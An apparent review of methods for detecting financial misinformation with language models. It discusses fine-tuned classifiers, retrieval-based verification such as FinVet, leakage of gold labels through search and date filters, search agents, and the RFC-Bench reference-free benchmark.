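| Rank | Team | System | Micro-F1 | ROUGE-1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dunamu ML | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned with extra claims | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.829 |
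| 2 | GGbond | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, tuned on text and images | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.792 |
| 3 | 1-800-SHARED-TASKS | Open models, tuned in two stages | 0.828 | 0.725 | 0.777 |
| 4 | Drocks | GPT-4o-mini, tuned | 0.788 | 0.743 | 0.765 |
| 5 | GMU-MU | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 0.758 | 0.579 | 0.668 |
| 6 | Ask Asper | GPT-4o-mini, tuned, with a second model revising | 0.782 | 0.511 | 0.647 |
| 7 | Team FMD LLM | Llama-3.2-1B, tuned | 0.645 | 0.518 | 0.581 |
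| 8 | Capybara | Untuned models with web search | 0.722 | 0.303 | 0.513 |
| – | FMDLlama | Organisers' baseline | 0.718 | 0.450 | 0.584 |
| – | GPT-3.5-turbo | Organisers' baseline, untuned | 0.701 | 0.261 | 0.481 |

Dunamu ML and GMU-MU started from the same Llama model. GMU-MU tuned it directly on the challenge data. Dunamu ML first added claims from MOCHEG, a general collection of fact-checks, and used GPT-4 to write evidence for them so that they resembled Fin-Fact records. For each claim, the team then searched this material for similar claims and used them as worked examples. Its model gave the right verdict on about 70 more of the 780 claims than GMU-MU's. Some of this lead could come from leakage, because MOCHEG draws on PolitiFact and Snopes, two of the sites behind Fin-Fact. The organisers don't mention a check for test claims among the added ones in their overview.

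1-800-SHARED-TASKS tuned five open models to give only a label, then trained the best ones further to give a label and an explanation together. In the first stage the answer contains only the label, so a long explanation cannot outweigh it. The team's micro-F1 was the second best, which is consistent with this reasoning, but choosing among five base models may have helped as much.

In *Deloitte (Drocks) at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, Abburi, Chandler and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on just 918 claims. Only 306 training claims were labelled "not enough information", so they used 306 true and 306 false claims to match. They left out the images because many links were broken and many pictures were irrelevant. On 196 validation claims, fine-tuning raised micro-F1 from 0.665 to 0.776, or about 22 more correct verdicts, and ROUGE-1 from 0.319 to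 0.726.

ROUGE affected the ranking more than the verdicts did because it varied more between teams. Ask Asper tuned the same OpenAI model as Drocks and nearly matched its micro-F1, but finished two places lower. Ask Asper used a second model to revise the first one's explanations, which may have moved them away from the fact-checkers' wording. Team FMD LLM scored 0.1 higher overall than GPT-3.5-turbo even though it got more verdicts wrong.

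The top systems also seem to have learned to copy from the fact-check text in the prompt. Dunamu ML's ROUGE-2 was 0.787, barely below its ROUGE-1 of 0.812, so nearly all the words it shared with the references came in the same order. GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote its own explanations, had a ROUGE-2 of 0.099 and a ROUGE-1 of 0.261.

### A shortcut and the order of the answer

Kawamura, who entered alone as Team FMD LLM, found a flaw in the challenge data. The fact-checker's summary was missing from 364 of the training claims, and 339 of those were labelled true. Answering "true" when the summary is missing and "false" otherwise gets 62.1% of the training claims right without using their text, compared with about 46% for always answering "false".

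FMDLlama and Drocks both received the summary as part of the input, so they could have learned this rule in training, while untuned models could not. Some of the benefit of tuning on Fin-Fact may therefore come from detecting an empty field.

Kawamura tested this by adding a line to the prompt that showed whether the summary was empty. Micro-F1 on the public test claims fell from 0.736 to 0.697, so this one-billion-parameter model didn't use the pattern. But the added line used the words "True" and "False", which were also verdict names, and this could easily have confused such a small model. Running FMDLlama or Drocks with all the summaries removed would be a more direct test.

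Kawamura also compared two orders of answering. Giving the label first scored 0.736, while giving the explanation first scored 0.606, even though writing out the reasoning before answering often helps language models. The result doesn't show that reasoning hurts, because the training explanations were passages from fact-check articles, often without any step-by-step reasoning.

The order also affects what readers can learn from an explanation. FMDLlama and Drocks both write the label first, so the explanation that follows cannot have influenced the verdict. Their explanations may be accurate, but they don't show how the models reached their verdicts.

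### Training a small verifier on artificial errors

In *FISCAL*, Sharma and colleagues train a model for a narrower job, which is to decide whether a document supports a claim about a number. They start with extracts from company filings and have a language model pull out single numerical claims. Other programs then produce new versions of each pair:

- To make supported examples, they reword the claim, or summarise the document while keeping the relevant facts.
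- To make unsupported examples, they insert a contradiction into the document, remove the evidence, change a value slightly, or attribute the figure to another year or company.

Two other language models check every pair, and a pair stays in the dataset only if both agree on it. The training set has 14,304 pairs and the test set has 1,784. Sharma and colleagues used LoRA to tune MiniCheck-7B, an existing fact-checking model, to answer with a single token, "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" is the confidence score, and users can set their own threshold for accepting a claim.

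A "no" from this verifier doesn't mean that the claim is false. One claim correctly says that Kraft Heinz had $2,100 million in other non-current assets at the end of 2019, as its balance sheet shows. The gold label is "not supported" because a sentence that the generator evidently inserted into the document changes the figure to $2,050 million. Another claim is that PepsiCo recorded "a tax payment of negative $309million". The cash flow statement has the figure in brackets, which means that the company paid $309 million, whereas a negative payment sounds like a refund. The untuned MiniCheck's "no" was therefore defensible, but it was marked wrong because the gold label is "supported".

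On artificial pairs like those in its training data, the tuned model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 86.7%, compared with 89.5% for GPT-4o. On FinDVer, whose claims come from human annotators, it rose from 69.2% to 75.6%. Sharma and colleagues compare this with 78.5% for GPT-4o and 80.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. The comparison is rough because the tuned model was probably tested on a different set of claims. The other models' scores are all multiples of half a point, which is consistent with a set of 200 claims, but 75.6% of 200 is not a whole number.

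The Fin-Fact result is weaker than it looks. Accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.6%, but the reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that one of the two labels accounts for 61% to 63% of the test claims, so a program that always gave that label would do about as well as the tuned model. The abstract says the model rivals GPT-4o on both outside datasets, but the paper gives no GPT-4o score for Fin-Fact. It also doesn't explain how Fin-Fact's three labels became two.

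Sharma and colleagues also removed one kind of artificial example at a time. Without the reworded claims, recall fell from 85% to 53%, which they attribute to the loss of variety in wording. A simpler possibility is that the model saw fewer supported examples and so learned to answer "no" more often. Removing the summaries, which are also supported examples, had a similar but smaller effect. Separating the two explanations would require replacing the removed examples with others that have the same label.

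### Are small specialised models worth training?

A seven-billion-parameter verifier that answers with one token can check far more claims for the same money than a large model that writes a paragraph. Training is cheap too, since Kawamura needed only one V100, a graphics processor from 2017. A bank can also keep a draft earnings report private by checking it with such a model on its own computers, whereas a tuned GPT-4o-mini runs on OpenAI's servers. A tuned model should also keep to the required answer format, which matters if another program has to read the verdict.

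That last advantage can disappear when the task changes. In the *MFMDQwen* experiments, Liu and colleagues tested FMDLlama on 140 claims from FinDVer, which it had not seen in training. It got 61.4% right, while the untuned Llama-3.1-8B got 72.1%, a difference of 15 claims. Liu and colleagues note that both models often replied that they could not answer. The sample is small, but the results show no sign that training on Fin-Fact and FinGuard taught FMDLlama to check financial claims in general. MFMDQwen scored 70.0% on these claims, below the 75.0% of its untuned base model, even though its training data included 554 other FinDVer items.

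Models trained to compare a claim with a document seem to transfer better. The *FISCAL* verifier improved on FinDVer, for example, and *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that, outside finance, tuning on detailed types of error raised a model's average on six benchmarks from 72.5% to 83.7%. This makes sense, because comparing a claim with a text is much the same task in any dataset, while a clue such as a missing summary exists only in Fin-Fact.

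Adding financial training data also isn't always the best way to improve a checker. *FinGround* (2026) presents a system that checks chatbots' answers to financial questions, and compares it with two existing checkers adapted with 500 and 1,000 financial examples. The adaptation raised both checkers' F1 scores by 5 to 7 points, but FinGround still led by 10 to 12 points. The gap was widest on claims that depended on tables or required arithmetic, which the system recalculates.

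A tuned model also has to compete with newer general models. On the same 140 FinDVer claims, Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025 about the size of FMDLlama, reached 80.7% with its reasoning mode on and no special training. If a model is tuned for accuracy alone, the next free release may do better. The cost and privacy advantages last longer, although an untuned model that runs on the user's own computer has the same ones.

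Finally, fine-tuning on old fact-checks can teach a model outdated facts. The reference explanation for the tax claim begins "Today, tax rates range from 10 percent", and gives 35% as the top rate. That was correct at the time, but the top federal income tax rate has since risen to 37%. A model that learned the sentence would present the old rate as current. Retraining would correct the error only until the law changed again, whereas a model that receives the current rates along with the claim doesn't need to memorise them.

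## Retrieving evidence for a verdict

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents or the web for evidence, such as current tax rates, and giving it to the model with the claim. It also gives readers a source they can check. However, a system that searches for a claim from an old dataset may find the published fact-check that supplied the gold label, in which case its score partly measures how well it looks up answers.

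### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose the claim is that Kraft Heinz had $2,100 million in other non-current assets at the end of 2019. A typical system checks it in five steps:

1. **Form a query.** The simplest query is the claim itself. A language model can also write a shorter one, such as "Kraft Heinz balance sheet 2019".
2. **Embed the texts.** An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system does this in advance for every passage in its collection, and then for the query.
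3. **Rank the passages.** The system compares the query's vector with each passage's vector and sorts the passages by similarity.
4. **Pass the best passages to the model.** The model receives the claim and, typically, the top three to ten passages.
5. **Return a verdict with a source.** The model gives its verdict, and the system names the document behind it, here the company's annual report.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

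cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the claim's vector is (2, 1) and a passage's vector is (1, 2), the top of the fraction is 4 and each vector has length √5, so the similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. A passage with the vector (−1, 2) would have a similarity of 0.

Two texts with a high similarity are about the same thing, but they may disagree. "Sales rose in 2023" and "Sales fell in 2023" will usually have similar vectors, so the language model has to distinguish between them.

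An older method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so it works well for company names and exact figures. Many systems combine the two rankings by scoring each passage as the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over both lists. A passage ranked first in one list and third in the other scores 1/61 + 1/63.

### When someone supplies the right document

Retrieval is easiest when the checker already has the document that settles the claim, as in *FinDVer*. *FinDVer* contains 2,400 claims about 523 annual and quarterly reports that American companies released in early 2024. Each report has tens of thousands of words and about 40 tables.

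The claims require three types of reasoning. The table compares GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from 2024, with two computer science students and two finance professionals.

| Type of claim | What the checker has to do | GPT-4o | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | Find facts in the text and tables | 80.7% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Numerical reasoning | Calculate from figures in the report | 71.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
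| Knowledge-intensive reasoning | Apply outside financial knowledge or rules | 76.8% | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| All | | 76.2% | 86.7% | 93.3% |

The human scores are rough because they come from only 60 claims, 20 of each type. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage, since it received only the ten passages or tables that an embedding model ranked highest. On the 700 development claims, those ten items contained on average 52% of the evidence that annotators had marked, and GPT-4o's accuracy was 75.3%. Its accuracy rose to 82.4% with the whole report in the prompt, almost the same as the 83.0% it reached with exactly the marked evidence. The professionals could presumably read the whole report, so a fairer estimate of the gap between them and GPT-4o is about 11 percentage points rather than 17.

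Smaller models did worse with the whole report than with retrieved passages. Qwen2-7B, for example, scored 67.4% with ten passages and 53.6% with the whole report. Retrieval within a single report thus partly compensates for a model's difficulty with long texts, and should matter less as models improve.

With ten passages, GPT-4o also improved from 69.4% when it had to answer immediately to 75.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Numerical claims were still the hardest for it. A model could do well on many other tests without such reasoning, since *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) finds that high scores on a popular collection of verification datasets mostly reflect locating and matching text.

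The small *FISCAL* verifier may do slightly worse on FinDVer than Qwen2.5-7B, an untuned model of the same size. The tuned verifier scored 75.6% and Qwen 77.2%, but these scores are directly comparable only if both models were tested on the same claims. They may have been, because the verifier's precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a test on exactly 250 claims, half of them supported, and FinDVer's development set has 250 extraction claims. Qwen wrote out its reasoning, however, which takes far more computation than the verifier's single token.

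### When the system has to find the evidence

A system that checks a post about a company has to find the relevant filing itself. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder this makes the task, using 293 general claims. A nine-billion-parameter model checked the claims first with small collections built from the annotators' evidence, then by searching the full sources, which included about 20 million Wikipedia passages. With a single search per claim, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset. More elaborate search procedures, including an agent that chose its own searches, did not recover the loss.

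Finding the evidence did not guarantee a correct verdict either. In the small collections, one search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, although the prompt contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model declined to decide on 15 of those 33 claims. It gave definite verdicts on the other 18, but an automatic check on the consistency of its replies overturned them.

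One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The model read the right sentence, so a better search engine would not have prevented its error. It concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The automatic check found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

### How FinVet works

FinVet, the checking system by Araya and Liao, searches for its own evidence using three independent pipelines. Two search the same store of claims, one using Meta's Llama 3.3 and the other Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B. The third sends the claim to Google's Fact Check Tools, a search service for published fact-checks. If the service finds nothing, Llama judges the claim without evidence.

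The store contains 85% of Fin-Fact, or about 2,860 claims with their labels, evidence and sources. The remaining 505 or so claims are used for testing.

How a retrieval pipeline handles a claim depends on the cosine similarity s between the claim and the closest record in the store. One example is the claim that the law H.R. 2847 would make the dollar collapse on 1 July 2014. The records and numbers in this example are invented.

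- **s is 0.6 or more.** The closest record is "A new law will destroy the dollar this July", labelled false, and s = 0.78. The pipeline copies the label, the evidence and the source from this record and reports a confidence of 0.78. The language model does not judge the claim at all.
- **s is at least 0.4 but below 0.6.** The closest record is about the law's rules on foreign accounts, and s = 0.50. The model receives the claim with the retrieved records, answers "false" and rates its own confidence at 0.90. The pipeline averages the two numbers and reports 0.70.
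- **s is below 0.4.** The closest record is about a state budget, and s = 0.30. The pipeline ignores it and prompts the model to consider the claim as a financial analyst, a specialist in political misinformation, a government policy analyst and an investigative journalist. The model answers "false" with a confidence of 0.90. The pipeline reports this number unchanged and gives the source as "Parametric Knowledge", meaning that the answer came from the model's own parameters.

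FinVet then chooses among the three pipelines. If Google's service has returned a published fact-check, FinVet automatically uses that fact-check's verdict. Otherwise it uses the answer with the highest confidence. If all three confidences are zero, the verdict is "not enough information".

This rule can favour answers without evidence. In the example, the reported confidence is highest when the pipeline has found nothing useful. The rule would also choose an unsupported guess by Llama with a stated confidence of 0.90 over a label copied from a record with s = 0.65. Copying labels is risky too. If the store contains a true claim that a state's taxes rose, a false claim that they fell could easily pass the 0.6 threshold and receive the label "true".

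### What the FinVet scores show

Araya and Liao tested the whole system and several of its parts. They also tested GPT-3.5 with no evidence.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinVet | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Fact-check lookup, with Llama as fallback | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Fact-check lookup alone | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Retrieval pipeline with Llama | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
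| Retrieval pipeline with Mixtral | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The whole system clearly does better than any of its parts. Adding the two retrieval pipelines to the lookup with its fallback raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, which is about 40 more correct verdicts.

But the lookup can leak the gold labels through its search results. Fin-Fact took its labels from PolitiFact, Snopes and FactCheck.org, and Google's service collects fact-checks from publishers like these. For many test claims, it can therefore return the article that the gold label came from. Given this, the lookup's precision of 0.84 is surprisingly low. Some matches may have been to different claims, and other errors could come from Fin-Fact's unexplained conversion of PolitiFact's six ratings into three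 labels.

The lookup was right on 49 of every 100 test claims, more than half of the 84 that FinVet got right. If the scoring counted a claim without a match as an error, the lookup found a match for roughly 58% of the claims (0.49/0.84). If the scoring instead treated a missing match as "not enough information", some of the 49 correct answers were correct by default, and the lookup found fewer matches.

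Under the first assumption, FinVet also got 35 of the remaining 42 claims right, or 83%. That is hard to explain, because neither retrieval pipeline was right on more than 58% of the whole test set. The claims without a published fact-check may have been unusually easy, or many of them may have had near copies in the store. The paper doesn't give separate scores for claims with and without a match, which would help settle this.

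Near copies are likely because several sites often check the same rumour. A Snopes claim in the test set could have a PolitiFact version in the store, and if their similarity were above 0.6, FinVet would copy the PolitiFact label. Araya and Liao don't report how many test claims this affected. The two retrieval pipelines share a store and should give identical answers above 0.6, but their accuracies differ by 14 points, so at least 14% of the claims must have fallen below the threshold. Araya and Liao chose the thresholds through repeated trials on Fin-Fact. They write that they used the test claims only to measure performance, but they don't specify which claims they used in these trials.

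The fact-check lookup still helps with old hoaxes that come back. But a new falsehood has no fact-check yet, and in languages with few fact-checkers it may never get one. When a story like Sun Zheyuan's about an earthquake at the soda ash plant first appeared, FinVet would have depended on its retrieval pipelines and Llama's unsupported judgment.

### Testing with a date cut-off

A researcher could estimate how much of FinVet's score depends on answers published later. They would find the date each test claim first circulated, remove every fact-check, web page and stored record published after that date, then run the system again and measure how far accuracy falls.

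This test would require finding out when each claim first appeared, because Fin-Fact's date field seems to give the date of the fact-check. Some gold labels would also have to change to "not enough information", which was the only safe verdict on the soda ash claim on its first evening.

Some new claims can still be checked under a cut-off. When the post about Kevin Hassett and the tariff pause spread on 7 April 2025, PolitiFact had not yet published its article, but the Fox News interview had already aired. A system with the transcript could have detected that Hassett had not confirmed a pause.

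#### Blocking the fact-checkers

Blocking fact-checkers' websites is simpler than checking dates. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this with claims from PolitiFact in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, using one model to write search queries and another to summarise the results. A GPT-4 version from January 2024 had a macro-F1 of 58.9% without search, 70.3% with search, and 66.9% with PolitiFact blocked from the search. GPT-3.5 scored 60.3% with search, whether or not PolitiFact was blocked. The two GPT-4 search scores are each uncertain by more than six points either way, so the 3.4-point drop may be due to chance.

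Blocking one site can also leave its verdict available elsewhere. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) points out that other organisations may have checked the same claim or repeated the verdict. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) counts evidence as leaked if it relies on a fact-check of the same claim or contains information that became available only after the claim was made.

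An AI system that searches the open web could find the benchmark it is being tested on. Fin-Fact, for example, is on Hugging Face with its labels. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that only reveal a benchmark's name from pages that give context for a test question and pages that contain the answer.

#### Why search engines' date filters leak

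*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) presents the dataset QuanTemp++. It takes both precautions by excluding more than 150 fact-checking sites and using the search engine's "before:" filter to omit pages published after the claim.

Search engines' date filters are unreliable. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested them on 393 forecasting questions whose answers are now known. They set the cut-off to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. Google returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. A language model identified the leaks, and it mostly agreed with human annotators on a sample of 134 pages.

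Some pages had changed since publication, and others gave the wrong date. One 2016 article about North Korean missiles appeared beside a list of related articles that mentioned a launch in December 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that a search engine ranks old pages with today's algorithms, which may favour pages that later events made important. The safest solution is to search a copy of the web saved before the cut-off, as El Lahib and colleagues recommend.

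The leaks made forecasts much more accurate. El Lahib and colleagues measured the Brier score on 93 questions, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly.

#### How much later evidence helps a fact-checker

The effect on fact-checking seems to be smaller, at least when the evidence excludes existing fact-checks. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, worked out publication dates for the evidence in AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web. They removed evidence from fact-checking sites and tested Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, on 2,513 claims. Its accuracy was 78.2% with only the evidence they could date to before the claim, and 84.4% with all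 the evidence.

Evidence published after the claim explains only part of that gap. Lu and Setiawan found no evidence with a suitable date for 54% of the claims, so the restricted model had none to use. For the remaining claims, later evidence added at most 3.1 points. On QuanTemp++, it made no measurable difference because only 4% of the evidence in that dataset was published after the claim.

FinVet could lose much more than this under a cut-off, because its lookup returns the kind of evidence that Lu and Setiawan removed before they started.

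A cut-off date on search also does not remove what the model learned in training. Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B claims without any evidence and replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders. The share of true claims it correctly identified fell from 42% to 13%, although overall accuracy fell by only three points. GPT-2-XL, whose training text predates nearly all the claims, did not show this drop, which suggests that Qwen3-14B had been using outcomes it had learned in training. A clean test therefore needs claims newer than the model's training text and evidence older than the claim.

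### Capybara

Capybara was the only team in the 2025 challenge whose paper described using retrieval instead of fine-tuning. According to Liu and colleagues, the team used SerpAPI, a service that returns search engine results, to collect summarised evidence for each claim. It then prompted several language models to reason step by step using a "Financial Chain of Thought" organised around alignment, accuracy and generalisation, three terms the organisers do not explain.

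The team finished last mainly because its explanations shared few words with the reference explanations. Its system had no training on Fin-Fact, but its verdicts were about as accurate as those of the fine-tuned FMDLlama, with about three more claims correct.

It is unclear how much the search contributed. The organisers' overview gives no score for Capybara without retrieval or without the reasoning prompt, and doesn't mention whether the search excluded fact-checks. The challenge data already included text from the fact-check articles, so the search may have added little new information.

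Step-by-step reasoning may help most when a model has good evidence. It raised GPT-4o's score on FinDVer, but lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on Fin-Fact from 50% to 37% when the model had no evidence. The two tests used different models and claims, so they don't establish that evidence explains the difference.

### Search agents in 2026

A search agent is a language model that decides what to search for, which pages to open and when to stop. Recent tests show that agents have become good at finding financial facts, but these tests mostly use questions or companies' own statements rather than false claims that are circulating.

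*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on 123 questions written by finance experts, with tools for searching the web, reading pages and running code. One question is what share of American social media advertising revenue Meta earned in 2025. To answer it, the agent has to add up four quarterly figures from Meta to get $85.278 billion, find the market total of $117.70 billion in an industry report, and divide the first by the second to get 72.45%. An agent that can do this could also check a post that puts the share at 90%.

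The graders split each question into separate requirements for the sources, the figures and the calculation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 met 87.6% of all requirements. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met every requirement on 88 of the 123 questions (71.5%), more than any other model tested. Both models are from 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

Across all models, 17.5% of correct answers lacked part of the required evidence, compared with 8.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34.6% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Missing evidence matters when detecting misinformation because a reader who doubts a verdict needs to be able to trace it to a source.

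A model can quote a filing exactly and still give the wrong number. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, asked ten small open models for figures from company filings, along with the page and a word-for-word quotation containing the number. Depending on the model and set-up, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 were wrong but passed every automatic check. When the models answered directly, 57% of these errors were in the scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions, and 30% were in the period or column.

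*FinVerify* (2026) describes a checker that compares an agent's figure with a fixed set of documents, with an optional cut-off date. It checks the figure's source, period, unit and definition as well as the arithmetic. Only two of the agent errors that guided its design were accounting or calculation errors, so repeating the calculation would have caught few of the agent's mistakes.

Agents do much worse when they have to judge whether a company kept its promises. In *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 forward-looking claims from the documents companies file before first selling shares to the public. Human annotators used later filings to decide whether each company had delivered, partly delivered, not delivered or reversed course, or whether the evidence was insufficient. Later evidence is not leakage here, because the task is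 to find out what happened after the claim.

Eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna from 2026, received up to eight passages per claim from filings and the web. Their accuracy ranged from 18.1% to 44.1%. The annotators labelled 36.9% of the claims "delivered", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored only about seven points below the best model. The task is hard partly because "delivered" is difficult to distinguish from "partly delivered", a problem that a true-or-false test would avoid. The passages may also have lacked the evidence that the annotators used, and the accuracy scores do not separate these retrieval failures from errors of judgment.

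Checking a strong model's answers raises the base-rate problem again. *VeriFin* (2026) presents a program that accepts or rejects models' financial answers, or abstains. Of 600 answers by GPT-5.5 to questions about company filings, it accepted 560, all of them correct, and rejected 37 correct answers and three wrong ones. Accepting every answer would have been right 597 times, compared with 563 for the checker, but would have let the three wrong answers through.

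## Judging a passage from its text alone

Retrieval can't help when there is no evidence to find, as on the evening Sun Zheyuan posted his earthquake articles. Researchers developed reference-free detection for these cases. The model judges a passage, often a whole paragraph, from the text alone, without being given evidence or allowed to search for it.

Models without special training do little better than guess at this task, while fine-tuned ones have scored about 96% on paragraphs from the same dataset. Much of that score probably comes from how researchers made and divided the data, and little from recognising falsehood.

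### The case for judging without evidence

*All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, the paper that presents RFC-Bench, argues that a defence against financial misinformation has to work "before any external verification or comparison is possible". The AP tweet supports this, since the market had moved before the agency denied the story. MisD, a 2026 workshop that ran a competition on the task, encourages the use of models that assess causality, coherence and credibility without outside sources. Even a weak detector could help human checkers decide which posts to read first.

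Some false passages contain claims that a reader can doubt without looking anything up, such as a guaranteed return of 30% a month. But an ordinary news paragraph about a company's results usually contains nothing so suspicious, and RFC-Bench consists of such paragraphs. It also allows only the answers "true" and "false", so a model can't reply that there is not enough information.

### How RFC-Bench works

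RFC-Bench contains 1,826 pairs of English news paragraphs, each with a real paragraph and an altered copy. The researchers collected the titles and summaries of 1,404 Yahoo Finance articles published between April and December 2025 about 223 US-traded stocks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then rewrote them, using a different prompt for each of four kinds of alteration. The examples in the table are based on the researchers' own illustrations.

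| Alteration | Pairs | Example | What the rewrite must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | 532 | A share that rose by 5% now fell by 5% | Companies, dates, events and nearly all figures |
| Changed numbers | 703 | Revenue growth of 8% becomes 28% | Whether each figure went up or down |
| Stronger tone | 253 | Experts who found a share attractive now urge investors to go "all-in" | Every fact and figure |
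| Changed cause | 338 | Raw material costs replace tariffs as the reason for lower profits | The outcome |

A finance expert reviewed all the rewritten paragraphs and corrected or removed the bad ones. A second expert checked a sample of 10% to 15%, depending on the alteration. Two trained annotators then judged whether each rewrite followed the rules. They agreed on 94% of the paragraphs overall, but on only 85% of those rewritten in a stronger tone, probably because it is hard to say how much exaggeration is too much. After the experts settled the disputed cases, 1,826 of the original 2,042 pairs remained.

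The researchers tested 15 models, counting one Qwen3 model twice, with its reasoning mode on and off. In the reference-free task, the model reads one paragraph and answers "true" or "false". In the paired task, it receives the real paragraph and an altered copy, and names the alteration. The table shows seven of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025. The middle column gives the accuracy on single paragraphs with eight labelled examples in the prompt.

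| Model | One paragraph | One paragraph, eight examples | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 53.6% | – | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 53.0% | 49.9% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.7% | 58.2% | 96.9% |
| FMDLlama | 51.8% | – | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0% | 50.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.7% | – | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2% | 57.7% | 97.7% |

On single paragraphs, all 15 models scored between 45% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best score with examples in the prompt was 58.4%, from GPT-4.1 with two examples. When given both versions of a paragraph, 12 of the 15 models scored between 85% and 98%. The scores exclude unusable replies, which made up about 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers on single paragraphs.

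*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* concludes from the gap between the two tasks that models accept plausible text by default and question it only when they can see an alternative. This doesn't follow, because the paired task only requires the model to describe the difference between the two versions, not to decide which is false. A fairer comparison would show both versions in random order and ask which one is real.

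### The Hilton example

*Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* includes two versions of a paragraph that show how little the text alone can reveal about whether it is true. Shares of the hotel company Hilton Worldwide are "Up 11.2% Since Last Earnings Report" in the real version and "Up 0.6%" in the altered one. The rest of the text is identical, including the question of whether the rise can continue and the promise of a look at earnings estimates.

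Both figures are ordinary for a share over 30 days, and nothing else in the paragraph depends on them. A reader who doesn't know Hilton's share price has as much reason to believe one version as the other. Giving both versions the same answer gets one right, while calling one true and the other false gets both right or both wrong by chance.

The headline "Can It Continue?" is a weak clue to which figure is real. It sounds more natural after a rise of 11.2% than after 0.6%, but it looks like a template that a publisher reuses for any share that has gone up. If it made a careful reader 55% confident that the larger figure was real, the reader would be right about 55% of such pairs. A bigger model or longer reasoning would not raise that accuracy much, because the paragraph lacks the share price data needed to tell which figure is real.

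The example also weakens the case for banning evidence. Anyone can look up Hilton's share price in seconds, so there is already evidence to check the story against. Most of the revenue figures and price targets in RFC-Bench can be checked just as easily. An invented factory accident is a much better example of a story that nobody can check at first, but it would also be hard to detect from a well-written paragraph.

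A model can still use knowledge from its training. Models trained after 2025 may have read the original articles, in which case RFC-Bench partly tests their memory. Older models can be misled by outdated knowledge. One rejected a paragraph about the Chinese carmaker NIO because its answer treated the year as 2023 and the second quarter of 2025 as still in the future. The answer counted as correct because the paragraph had been altered.

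### Which alterations give themselves away

A reader can detect a false number from the text alone if it conflicts with other numbers in the passage. If a paragraph says that sales rose from $100 million to $110 million, a growth rate of 28% must be wrong. But the rewriting rules require all the figures to change and to remain plausible and consistent, so the reviewers probably removed many such errors.

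Number changes account for 703 of the 1,826 pairs, or 38.5%, which is enough by itself to limit the accuracy a detector can legitimately reach from the text alone. If a detector gets half of the paragraphs in those pairs right and all the remaining paragraphs right, its accuracy is 0.385 × 0.5 + 0.615, or about 81%.

A reversed direction is just as hard to detect when the reversal is complete, since "the share fell by 5%" is as believable as "the share rose by 5%". An incomplete reversal can leave a contradiction. In one draft, the bank Barclays "lowered" its price target for the manufacturer 3M from $164 to $170. The researchers list this among their removed and difficult cases. Removing such mistakes is reasonable if the aim is plausible text, but it also removes the paragraphs that a careful reader could have recognised as false. At least one remained, an altered paragraph in which NVIDIA's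 shares are "down more than 1,200% over three years", which is impossible because a share cannot fall by more than 100%.

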